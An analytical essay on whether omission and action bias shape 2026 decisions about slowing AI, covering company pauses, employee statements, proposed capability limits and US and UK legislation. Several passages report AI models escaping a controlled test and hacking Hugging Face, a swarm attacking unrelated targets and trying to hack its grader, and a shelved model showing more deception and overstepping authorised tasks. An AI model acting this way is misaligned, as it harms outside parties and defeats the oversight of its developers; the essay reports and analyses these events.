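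In *Accountability amplifies the status quo effect when change creates victims*, Tetlock and Boettger (1994) asked people to decide whether a drug that would help some patients and harm others should be on the market. Having to justify the decision strengthened their preference for the status quo. A director whose halt would protect many people but might harm a few is in a similar position, and may find it easier to defend leaving things alone than to defend a choice with identifiable victims.

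The best evidence on group discussion is from foreign policy. In *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues (2022) ran three large experiments on biases that can make conflict more likely, such as taking bigger risks to avoid a loss. Groups were about as biased as individuals, whether or not they had a leader. The experiments didn't test omission or action bias, but they give us reason to doubt that a committee would correct either one. When all the members lean the same way, discussion gives them more arguments for their position.

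Time pressure may matter more than any of these factors. Ramos and colleagues told some doctors to answer quickly and played distracting videos and sounds. These doctors had almost the same overall error rate as those who worked undisturbed, about 20%. But free beds strongly increased unsuitable admissions among the distracted doctors and had no detectable effect on the others. Time pressure may therefore make people more responsive to an irrelevant feature without making them less accurate overall. The evidence is shaky, since only 59% of the distracted group finished the questionnaire, compared with 83% of the others.

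### How AI decisions differ

The table compares these professions with people who decide how fast to develop AI.

| | Doctors | Politicians | Vaccine regulators in 2021 | AI decision-makers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feedback | Often within days, though a doctor seldom learns what would have happened otherwise | Slow and mixed with other causes | Counts of clots and infections within weeks | Quick for faults and misuse, absent for a catastrophe that hasn't happened |
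| Repetition | Many similar patients | Many votes, few of them alike | A few similar decisions | Frequent for test results, perhaps once for an industry-wide pause |
| Time pressure | Minutes to days | Usually weeks or months | Days | Hours for a run in progress, months for a law |
| Reversibility | Tests can stop, but some treatments are permanent | Most laws can change | A suspension can end, but deaths are permanent | A halt can end, but published model files can't be recalled |
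| Stakes | Usually one patient | A town or a country | Millions of people | From one company's money to everyone's survival |
| Competition | Little during treatment | Parties compete for votes | Little between regulators | Strong between companies and between countries |

Competition is the strongest reason to doubt that these findings apply to decisions about AI. None of the doctors in these studies had to worry that another hospital would take the lead if they cancelled a test, and Germany didn't fall behind a rival by suspending a vaccine for four days. A director who lets a training run continue may be thinking mainly about rivals, and that concern could far outweigh an effect of 20 or 30 points in a questionnaire.

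The lack of feedback is nearly as serious, but it affects the inference differently. Doctors see many patients and can learn from some of their mistakes, yet defaults still seem to influence them. People who decide about catastrophic AI risks get no such practice, so there is less reason to expect them to have unlearned a bias. A bias is also harder to detect in their decisions, because there is less evidence about what they should have done.

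Higher stakes might make a director think harder, or they might strengthen the fear of directly causing a disaster. The experiments can't settle this, because no real patients or countries were at risk.

The research on professionals is therefore most relevant to small, frequent decisions inside a company, such as whether to cancel a scheduled evaluation or minor training run. These resemble the doctors' choice about tests because the work is routine, it continues unless someone cancels it, and rivals are unlikely to notice whether it goes ahead. A decision to pause the whole industry has almost nothing in common with that choice, and a director's decisions on small runs may be of little use in predicting what the same director would do about a pause.

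## Decisions by AI companies and their researchers

In the second half of 2026, AI companies and their employees made several large, public decisions about the pace of AI. Most came from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and its rival Anthropic, which makes Claude. There was no experiment, so the best available test for bias is to work out what people would have done under each explanation and compare that with what they did.

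The table covers four explanations. A "reasoned change of mind" means people changed course because they learned something about the danger or about what slowing down could achieve.

| Decision | Omission bias predicts | Action bias predicts | Incentives predict | A reasoned change of mind predicts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Employees ask for ways to slow AI (July) | Few sign, or they ask for nothing that interrupts their own work | They back any measure, whether or not it would work | They ask for rules that also bind rivals | They sign after new evidence and care how the measure works |
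| OpenAI pauses training (August and September) | Runs continue unless a rule or an outsider stops them | A visible response, even if it reduces no risk | A pause that reassures the public and costs few sales | A pause in the affected work until engineers have fixed the problem |
| OpenAI withholds a model (September) | No release, if releasing still needs approval | A release or a hurried repair | A release, unless a scandal would cost more than the sales | No release, because the model failed a standard set in advance |
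| Rival leaders endorse slower progress (September) | Support that leaves current work unchanged | Drastic steps before anyone has settled the details | Support once rivals offer theirs | Support that follows new evidence and changes their plans |
| OpenAI's leaders propose shared limits (November) | Limits that start only when others agree | Limits announced before anyone knows whether they would help | Limits that suit OpenAI | Limits tied to a specific danger |

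### What the employees asked for

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement with 1,386 signatures. They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and then improve faster than people could understand or control it. The signatories included Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief executive and chief science officer, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

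The statement asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI, but doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories explain that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and Leo Gao of OpenAI added that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". This fits both the stag hunt described earlier, in which each company would hold back if it trusted the others to, and omission bias, since signing interrupted nobody's work. The signatories' response to a real offer of a binding agreement could distinguish between the two explanations, but they had no such offer.

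A comment by Ilya Sutskever, who heads the company Safe Superintelligence, is some evidence against action bias. He said that the effort must be international and that "a bad implementation can make things worse". Someone who only wanted something to be done would be less likely to worry about that.

The number of signatures is hard to interpret. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly to create *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows about a concern and knows that everyone else knows. Common knowledge is useful in a stag hunt, but it also makes each further signature less informative, because signing alone could damage a career, while signing alongside a thousand colleagues and the chief executive is fairly safe. The order in which people signed would be better evidence of their convictions than the total.

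### The Hugging Face incident and OpenAI's pauses

Also in July, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a swarm of AI agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program grading them. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) notes that they did keep to one limit by not manipulating people into giving them access. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet.

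OpenAI immediately stopped its most capable models from doing research work in which they could run code or use tools with internet access. It then checked each type of work separately before allowing it to resume. On 7 August, it concluded that Astra, an unreleased model, might have a critical level of hacking ability.

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning trains models by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold, while smaller runs continued.

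Stopping work in progress is an action, so these pauses are evidence against a strong omission bias at OpenAI, at least after a visible accident. Norm theory predicts this exception, since the accident made a response seem normal. Pure action bias doesn't explain the pauses well either, because OpenAI focused them on the work most likely to cause another escape and moved safety research into the new, more secure systems first. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, called the company's effort to avoid releasing misaligned models legitimate.

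Incentives are harder to rule out. Hacking another company exposes OpenAI to lawsuits and new laws, so a purely selfish company would also have wanted to prevent a repeat. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research, but the pause didn't keep Astra off the market for long. According to *Path to Astra*, by 1 September OpenAI had confirmed the model's critical rating and was preparing stronger safeguards for its release, which came two days later.

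Omission bias could better explain what OpenAI did before July. It monitored the training runs and internal uses it considered riskiest, but not every run in which models used tools. Wider monitoring was possible, and would have required an estimated 20% or so of the computing power used by the models being monitored. OpenAI may have thought the monitoring was not worth that much computing power, or it may have underestimated the danger. It may also be that nobody saw leaving those runs unmonitored as a decision.

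The second pause followed a smaller incident, in which a research model gained limited internet access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. This second escape was evidence that the August repairs hadn't been enough, which was a good reason to respond more strongly, even though a broader response to a smaller incident looks like action bias. OpenAI afterwards ran its frontier training without live internet access, which addresses the cause directly.

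During this pause OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. On 28 September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

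If a release needs someone's approval, withholding the model is an omission, so even a director with a strong omission bias might have shelved it. OpenAI's announcement in August that it would require stronger proof of good behaviour is better evidence of reasoning, because it came before these test results. If OpenAI had also set the exact pass mark beforehand, the decision followed a rule. A company could still adopt such a rule for selfish reasons, since a deceptive model might embarrass it or harm its customers.

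All this evidence is one-sided, because the public hears about pauses but seldom about runs that continued after a worrying test result. Two announced pauses can show that OpenAI is able to stop. To estimate an omission bias, researchers would also need to know how often it could have stopped and didn't.

### Four rivals agree in a day

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei argued that companies must slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. His plan begins with outside evaluators working inside each company, a step Anthropic committed to unilaterally. The later steps are coordination between companies in democracies and then between governments, including China's.

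Musk replied "Dario is right" an hour later. Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, called the direction correct at 7 p.m. (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

All three may have held these views already and been waiting for a rival to go first, since they are unlikely to have all learned something new about the danger in those nine hours. Pachocki had written six days earlier that no company had solved the safety problems well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer. In the earlier stag hunt example, a company should hold back only if it is at least 44% confident that its rival will too, and a public endorsement might raise that confidence a little.

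Political pressure was another incentive, as the midterm elections were 51 days away and legislators were calling for action on AI. In Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026), Altman accepts that pacing will have downsides but says they are justified to maintain confidence that US companies are developing AI responsibly. Protecting public confidence is a good aim, but it also benefits OpenAI. Omission bias also remains possible, because none of the three replies interrupted a training run.

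David Sacks, a former official in the Trump administration, raised two objections that day. One was that rivals without the same worries would catch up. Amodei partly agrees, saying that democracies can't safely slow down by more than their lead over China. But he also hopes slowing down will give safety research "an extra year or two". If the lead is eight months, democracies can't gain a year by slowing down on their own. They would also need an agreement with China or some way of slowing its companies, such as limits on chip exports. The dispute is therefore largely about how big the lead is and how well those measures would work, and someone can take either side without being biased.

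Sacks also suspected *regulatory capture*, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily, and said that if they didn't, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". The challenge is useful, but refusing it would prove less than Sacks claimed, because in a prisoner's dilemma a company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still lose by slowing down alone.

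OpenAI began its second pause eight days later. That is some evidence against the charge, though the escaped model was a more obvious reason to pause than Sacks's dare.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that companies shouldn't be setting the pace at all. He believes Amodei is sincere but says the proposals all happen to benefit Anthropic, which was winning the race at the time. He notes that Anthropic was still preparing to go public and concludes that its safety concerns came second to its commercial plans. He would rather have regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission hold companies liable for the harm they cause.

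Karpf's argument about who should decide is strong even if Amodei has no bias or selfish motive, because a sincere executive can be wrong and the public bears much of the risk. His evidence about motive is weaker. A company that is ahead does have a reason to want everyone to slow down, as in the earlier model where the leader pauses and the other country races. But Musk endorsed the essay within an hour, and his company wasn't ahead. Deciding to sell shares is also different from deciding how fast to train, although shareholders might later push for faster growth. OpenAI postponed its own share sale, which Altman attributed to safety work, but companies also postpone share sales for financial reasons, so the delay isn't decisive either.

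### Would extra time have been useful in 2023?

In March 2023, an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful models. Amodei says a pause "made little sense" at the time because nobody had a good answer to "what would you do with the extra time?" The models couldn't act coherently on their own, deceive people effectively or carry out cyberattacks. He compares studying them for safety to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

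The history of safety research gives this some support. One of OpenAI's main safety methods is to read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions. Pachocki explains that progress on models that reason in words made this possible, so researchers could hardly have developed the method if a pause had prevented those models from being built. This resembles Bostrom's argument for pausing late, when there is a real system to study.

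But governments could also have used the time to train inspectors, and companies could have used it to work out how to check each other's promises. In July 2026 *Pacing the Frontier*, whose signatories include Amodei, said that the world still lacked the tools to slow AI deliberately. Jasjeet Sekhon of Google DeepMind commented that people need to build these tools before they need them. Some of that work could have started in 2023 with the models that existed then.

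It could also have started without a pause. A pause would have helped by postponing the dangerous models, and a six-month delay in 2023 might have pushed the Hugging Face incident to early 2027. The real delay could have been shorter. Pachocki attributes most progress to growing computing power, so if factories had kept making chips during the pause, companies could have caught up quickly afterward. An early pause would therefore have given people building institutions some extra time, though probably less than six months, and it would probably have helped people studying models much less.

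Amodei's argument also doesn't explain why he called for slower progress in September 2026 rather than earlier. Models could already act on their own and find security flaws before then, so by his own standard extra time was already useful. He gives two other reasons for the timing: AI progress had sped up sharply since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face incident had shown what a swarm could do. Both developments were new, which fits a reasoned change of mind.

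Anthropic's incentives could also explain the timing. It was behind OpenAI in 2023 and ahead in 2026, when it had more to gain from everyone slowing down. Omission bias could also have delayed the change, since carrying on was easy until an accident made it feel like a choice. An internal document from 2024 or 2025 listing the conditions under which Anthropic would call for a slowdown would be good evidence for Amodei's account, especially if those conditions were first met in the summer of 2026.

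### OpenAI's proposed limits and Kaplan's reply

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit.

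Altman and Brockman suggested measuring progress by *perplexity*, which is lower when a model is better at predicting text. A model that always gives the correct next word a 1 in 10 chance has a perplexity of 10.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says the company "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control, but also calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". It doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Until other companies agree, the default is to carry on, which is what omission bias would favour. OpenAI's own explanation is competition. It said that its September pause had "a real competitive cost" and that shared rules would keep careful companies from falling behind. An unbiased company in a prisoner's dilemma would also ask for shared rules.

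The basis for the first limit is some evidence of careful reasoning, because someone who only wanted to announce a limit could have picked a round number. The limit is supposed to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, and Pachocki had already warned that OpenAI was becoming less able to do this by reading the models' reasoning.

Kaplan replied on 4 December in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He expected that limiting perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at difficult tasks without making it much better at predicting text.

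Each company might prefer a measure that restricts its rivals more than itself, so their disagreement could reflect incentives. But researchers can test Kaplan's objection by taking models with the same perplexity, giving them different amounts of reinforcement learning, and seeing whether some become much more dangerous. If some do, Kaplan is right about the measure, whatever Anthropic stands to gain. Pachocki, who first suggested perplexity, and Kaplan both signed the July statement, so they seem to agree that the world needs a way to slow AI but disagree about how to measure it.

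### Why researchers avoided the idea of slowing AI

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, complained that people who feared extinction from AI had barely considered trying to slow it down. They were willing to spend a decade on the enormous technical problem of making a superhuman AI safe, but dismissed slowing AI because it would require coordinating many people. Grace had no firm view on whether a slowdown would work, but argued that people shouldn't "apply such different standards of ambition" to the two projects.

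People gave Grace several reasons for dismissing the idea of slowing down AI. Some thought careful companies would slow down while reckless ones raced ahead. Others thought campaigning would offend friends at AI companies whose goodwill was useful for safety. Grace suspected that some people also had motives they would be less willing to defend, such as hoping AI would arrive in time to save their own lives, or finding it too interesting to build minds to give it up. Asking others to slow down also felt like interfering in their project, which seemed to need more justification than working on one's own.

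That last motive is similar to omission bias, but these people were reluctant to obstruct someone else rather than to act in general, since they were taking on a very ambitious technical project. The pleasure in making improvements that Patt and Zeckhauser described could push in the same direction, because a new safety method is a visible improvement, unlike a slowdown.

Grace argued that technological restraint is more common than people think. Her examples include human cloning and the recombinant DNA research that biologists chose to suspend in the 1970s. She also cites a US ban on human trials of strep A vaccines, which regulators kept in place for about thirty years although the infection kills about 500,000 people a year worldwide. These examples are good evidence that societies can hold back a valuable technology, though not that they do so wisely. The vaccine trial ban may itself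 have been a case of omission bias.

In 2022, slowing AI was nearly taboo among the people Grace knew, but by September 2026 the heads of four leading companies had endorsed some version of it. Pachocki wrote that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would "become commonplace". But the double standard hasn't disappeared. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". Two months earlier, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had admitted that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Grace could fairly ask why having no plan rules out a pause but not superintelligence. Amodei can answer that he also objects to a pause for reasons other than difficulty: AI's benefits are too great, and authoritarian states must not build it first.

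### Fear of speeding AI up

Other people in AI safety complain of the opposite, that researchers avoid useful work because they are so afraid of speeding AI up. A researcher may turn down a job at an AI company or keep a discovery private because it could help someone build a stronger model.

Suppose publishing a paper on detecting deceptive models would cut the chance of a serious accident by 0.3 percentage points, but would also help companies build faster, which would raise the chance by 0.1 points. Publishing would lower the risk by 0.2 points overall. A researcher shows omission bias if they withhold the paper because they would feel responsible for the added risk but not for the accidents the paper could have prevented.

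Nobody has precise figures for how much harm or good a paper will do, so a frightened researcher may accept a vague story about how it could do harm but dismiss an equally vague story about how it could help. One way to catch this error is to write down both stories and apply the same standard of evidence to each.

Many researchers reply that speeding up AI does real harm, because it leaves less time for safety work, and that they should weigh this harm case by case. That is reasonable, and withholding the paper would be right if its harm were 0.5 points instead of 0.1. A good compromise is to hold back an idea that others will need to discover anyway before they can build advanced AI, then work on it openly once someone else has published it.

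A reluctance to cause harm through one's own actions could explain both complaints, since it would make a researcher unwilling to obstruct other people's projects and unwilling to publish anything that might help them. But the complaints may be about different people, and both come from people with a side in the argument. They are a reason to look for omission bias, but measuring it would require a count of abandoned papers and rejected campaigns.

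### Two researchers at the same company

*OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon announced on 8 September that he was leaving Anthropic because he didn't want to contribute to its race with OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. Hubinger publicly agreed about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%, but said he believed Anthropic was trying its best.

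Omission bias can mean a dislike of acting or a dislike of causing harm directly, and the two predict opposite choices for a researcher deciding whether to leave an AI company. The first would lead the researcher to stay, because staying is the default, while the second would lead them to leave, because their work might contribute to a disaster. Either choice could therefore reflect bias, so attributing it to bias requires more evidence.

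A reasoned choice between staying and leaving depends mostly on what would happen otherwise. Staying might reduce the risk if Anthropic would replace a departing safety researcher with someone less careful, but leaving might reduce it if the researcher's presence mainly helps the company recruit and build faster. Pay complicates the comparison because it rewards staying. Coxon's decision went against both the default and his likely financial interest, so it is better evidence of conviction than a signature on a popular statement, though it isn't evidence that he was right.

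### Better evidence of motive

Public statements are weak evidence of motive because people tailor them to an audience. A chief executive's essay can reassure voters, attract staff and influence legislation, and an insincere author might write the same essay as a sincere one. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, said that technology companies have a long history of "messaging one thing" and paying lobbyists to do the opposite.

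The reasons people give for their decisions can mislead even when they are sincere. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) worries that candidates may cite such a practice because they want to fit in, which would give other companies a false idea of how much it matters. People can also be wrong about their own reasons. An executive with an omission bias would probably cite China or medical benefits rather than the bias.

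Choices that require a company to give something up are better evidence. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead to do what it thought was right. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic sometimes accepts a near-term loss and sometimes doesn't, and that outsiders can't always tell when it had no real choice. He argues that Anthropic encourages its rivals to improve their safety but also to race towards superintelligence.

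Several kinds of internal record would be more useful than any essay:

- **Dated risk estimates.** If directors' estimates rose before they decided to pause, they probably changed their minds for a reason. If the estimates rose only afterwards, they may have been justifying the decision.
- **Minutes and drafts.** These could show whether anyone discussed continuing as a choice, or whether only a halt needed arguments in its favour.
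- **Sales forecasts and bonus terms.** A pause that delayed no product and cost nobody a bonus says little about how a company would treat an expensive one.
- **Instructions to lobbyists.** A company that publicly asks for binding limits and privately works against them is probably not being held back by competition alone.
- **Logs of every serious alert.** They would include the cases in which a run continued, which public announcements leave out.

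OpenAI's alert logs would be especially valuable because of a rule the company described in August. When its monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is a false alarm. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the work. The run continues unless someone stops it, so letting it continue past the deadline with the alert unresolved is an omission that breaks the rule. If staff often did this, it would suggest a reluctance to intervene, provided they had time to act and nobody had pressed them to continue.

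In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and argued that developers should have to produce safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. That would make stopping the default. If OpenAI adopts this rule, its logs could show whether similar alerts lead to more halts than before, though better monitoring and more dangerous models might also change the number of halts.

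## Decisions by governments

A company changes its own default when it requires itself to finish safety documents before continuing a training run. A law can change the default for every company by deciding whether someone must prove that a model is safe or that it is dangerous. Under *licensing*, a company cannot release a model until someone shows that it is safe enough. Under *after-the-fact enforcement*, a company can release a model without permission, and the model stays available unless someone shows that it is dangerous.

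### One uncertain model under two laws

Suppose testers estimate a 20% chance that a new model would give terrorists serious help with a biological weapon. One country licenses a model only if that chance is below 5%. In another, a court can withdraw a model only if the chance is above 50%. (These figures are invented.) The model would stay off the market in the first country and remain on the market in the second, even though the evidence is the same. The same would happen to any model with a risk between 5% and 50%.

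Which country is right depends on how large the harm could be. If a safe model brings benefits *B* and a dangerous one does harm *H*, releasing a model that has a probability *p* of being dangerous is worthwhile on average if:

*p* < *B* / (*B* + *H*)

If the harm would be ten times the benefits, the limit is 1/11, or about 9%. The licensing country then holds back models with a risk between 5% and 9%, which it should release, while the other country leaves many on the market that it should withdraw. If the harm would equal the benefits, the limit is 50% and the court's rule is right.

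Legislators can therefore favour either default without bias if they think one mistake is worse than the other. They would show omission bias if they chose enforcement because they felt less responsible for deaths from a model that nobody stopped than for deaths that occurred because they had delayed a medicine.

The burden of proof also determines who benefits when a model's risks are unknown. A company that needs a licence loses money until it finishes its tests, so it has a reason to finish them. When a regulator enforces rules after the fact, it can't act without evidence, so the company, which knows the model best, has less reason to look for problems.

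A deadline can reverse the default again. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework in which a government body must evaluate each model before its release. The evaluators can't block a release, and the company can go ahead if the evaluators miss their deadline. With too few evaluators, the framework would amount to little more than a delay, even though it resembles licensing.

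### Two American bills

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Critics compared it with the main AI safety bill already in Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan had introduced in July. Neither bill would license models. The FRONTIER Act would license the outside evaluators who check the largest companies, but the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists no step at which the government approves a model.

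Both bills count an event as a catastrophe if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. Under both, an evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to alert the Commerce Department. The bills differ in what the department could do next.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First step | The Commerce Secretary suspends the model | The Commerce Department petitions a federal court |
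| The model during the dispute | Suspended | Available until a court blocks it |
| Who must be persuaded first | The Secretary | A judge |
| Evaluators | Need a licence | Register, with no licence |

Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order would take effect as soon as the company received it. The Secretary would normally have to give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but could skip this if the danger were too close to allow it. The company would then have 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary 30 days to decide. The order would lapse after at most 45 days unless a final order replaced it. A final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would require a new finding of danger.

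Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, writes that under Anthropic's draft, a judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. If experts disagreed about the model with a 20% risk, the department might well fail to prove its case, and the model would stay available. Under the FRONTIER Act, the same model might be off the market within days. Courts could overturn a final order only if it were arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, so the Secretary would probably win most close cases.

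The draft would also require the judge to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the company, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that it doesn't require the judge to consider the harm from *not* blocking it. This seems to write omission bias into law, though the draft is less one-sided than that suggests, because the department could only bring a case about a catastrophic risk, and the whole case would therefore be about the harm from inaction. Still, the department could prove the danger and lose because of the harm from blocking the model.

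Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse, but that the bar for using it can't be so high that nobody ever does. He compared the procedure with urgent cases in occupational safety. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) answers that factories pose ordinary dangers, whereas some mistakes with frontier AI are permanent. Mowshowitz wants the government to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards, with a quick route to court.

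That sequence is better when the harm could be irreversible and a wrongful suspension costs a few weeks of sales. But it depends on an honest Secretary. The FRONTIER Act puts the burden of proof on the Secretary at the hearing, but the Secretary also decides the outcome. Until a final order replaced a provisional one, courts could review the provisional order only on constitutional grounds.

In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain approval before letting foreign nationals use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic responded by blocking the models for everyone. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls the order an unprecedented use of export control laws, and the Cato Institute noted that the administration had not publicly explained it.

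Formally, companies could release models without permission by default at the time. Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* argues that nothing in the administration's stated policy told Anthropic that it needed permission for Fable. An unpredictable government can still create an informal licensing system, because companies will want private assurance before they release anything. In the R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation*, Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer warn that such orders will make companies "slow-walk new models".

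The draft therefore needs no bias to explain it, because a company that had just lost access to its own market would want a judge to check the Commerce Department's decisions. Hashim thinks business interests won out over safety, though he credits the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on models that escape control. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared AI with aviation and argued that the government should block or reverse the release of models that fail high safety standards. The draft is weaker than that comparison implies, since an airliner can't carry passengers until its maker has shown that it is safe.

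After the criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite the part of the draft that overrides state laws, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

### What counts as an overreaction

Critics call some government responses to AI hysterical and others complacent. The political scientist Moshe Maor offers more precise terms for these complaints. In *Policy Overreaction* (2012), he defines an *overreaction* as a policy that imposes costs on society without offsetting benefits. In later work, he defines an *underreaction* as a systematically slow or insufficient response to an increased risk or opportunity, or no response at all. A response is *disproportionate* if its costs don't fit its benefits or its means don't fit its ends.

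Calling a policy an overreaction or an underreaction is a judgement about the policy, not about the minds of the people who made it. An overreaction can come from action bias, a wish for votes or bad information, and Maor has argued that governments sometimes overreact deliberately. An underreaction likewise need not come from omission bias.

Maor allows the costs and benefits to be either real or perceived. This matters for AI because nobody can measure the benefit of preventing a catastrophe that might never have happened. Two people with different estimates of the danger can apply his definitions correctly and reach opposite conclusions. The definitions are still useful because they show what each side has to establish.

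| Decision | An overreaction if | An underreaction if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | A narrower limit would have dealt with the danger | Equally dangerous models stayed available |
| Keeping the House in session | Members pass a bill that closer study would have sunk | Members stay in Washington but settle nothing |
| A forced pause | It costs more than the risk it removes, or moves the risk abroad | It leaves out dangerous work inside companies |
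| British principles before a British law | The principles burden harmless uses of AI | Dangerous models arrive before the law does |

The June order has the clearest mismatch between target and effect. It concerned foreign nationals, but it resulted in nobody being able to use the models, partly through Anthropic's choice. The government may have known of a danger that justified this loss of access, but it didn't explain its decision, so outsiders can't weigh one against the other.

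### Pressure to act in September

By September 2026, after the summer's incidents and public warnings from AI companies' own staff, members of Congress were pleading with House Speaker Mike Johnson to keep Congress in session. Berkowitz describes them as begging him to "*do something*" about AI. Bar-Eli and colleagues used almost the same words for governments tempted to act in a weak economy. With an election approaching, the members also had an incentive to act, since voters tend to reward visible action.

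But staying in session is a mild response. It requires little, commits nobody to a particular law and keeps the option of passing one. Members also had AI bills to discuss. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by 17 September. If action bias were the main influence on Congress, at least a few might have moved faster. Going home is the default for a legislature, so the call to stay can equally be read as an attempt to overcome inaction.

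The members' later votes would be better evidence of their motives. A member who only wanted to be seen acting would support whichever bill came up first, while one who was worried about the danger would care about details such as who has to prove what, and might vote against a weak bill that overrode stronger state laws.

Politicians can also act on new evidence when there has been no accident. Obernolte had tried for months to find a Democrat who would support a bill that overrode state laws. According to LawAI, Trahan wrote that the announcement of Mythos's hacking abilities motivated her to support the broader bill from which the FRONTIER Act came. She was responding to what a model could do, before the summer's incidents, so her decision is better evidence of reasoning than a change of position in the week of a scandal.

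Senator Bernie Sanders went much further than his colleagues in the House, pushing for a forced pause that would make the most advanced AI illegal. Whether this is disproportionate depends on the danger. If the risk of extinction is several per cent and a pause would lower it noticeably, the break-even calculation described earlier could justify a year's delay. The same pause would be an overreaction if the risk is tiny or if Chinese companies would take the lead.

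The timing suggests action bias, but an incident can also give existing opponents of a technology a chance to press their case. In December 2025, long before the incidents, Sanders had called for a halt to building AI data centres. The incidents may have brought him a larger audience without changing his mind.

A fairer test for action bias would be to ask supporters of a forced pause what evidence would make them stop supporting it. Supporters who can name a test result or a level of security are treating the pause as a means to an end. Those who can't may value stopping for its own sake, or may think that nobody should build such AI at all, which is a moral view and not a bias.

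### Britain's decision to wait

On 30 November 2026, the UK Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out a plan to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) that Burnham had indicated these principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill. A parliamentary committee had asked for such a bill in September.

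There are good reasons to seek an international agreement before passing a British law. Most frontier companies are American, and a British law might do little more than keep their models out of Britain. An agreement could bind all the rivals at once, which matters if each company is racing because the others are. A law passed first might also conflict with the agreement and need rewriting.

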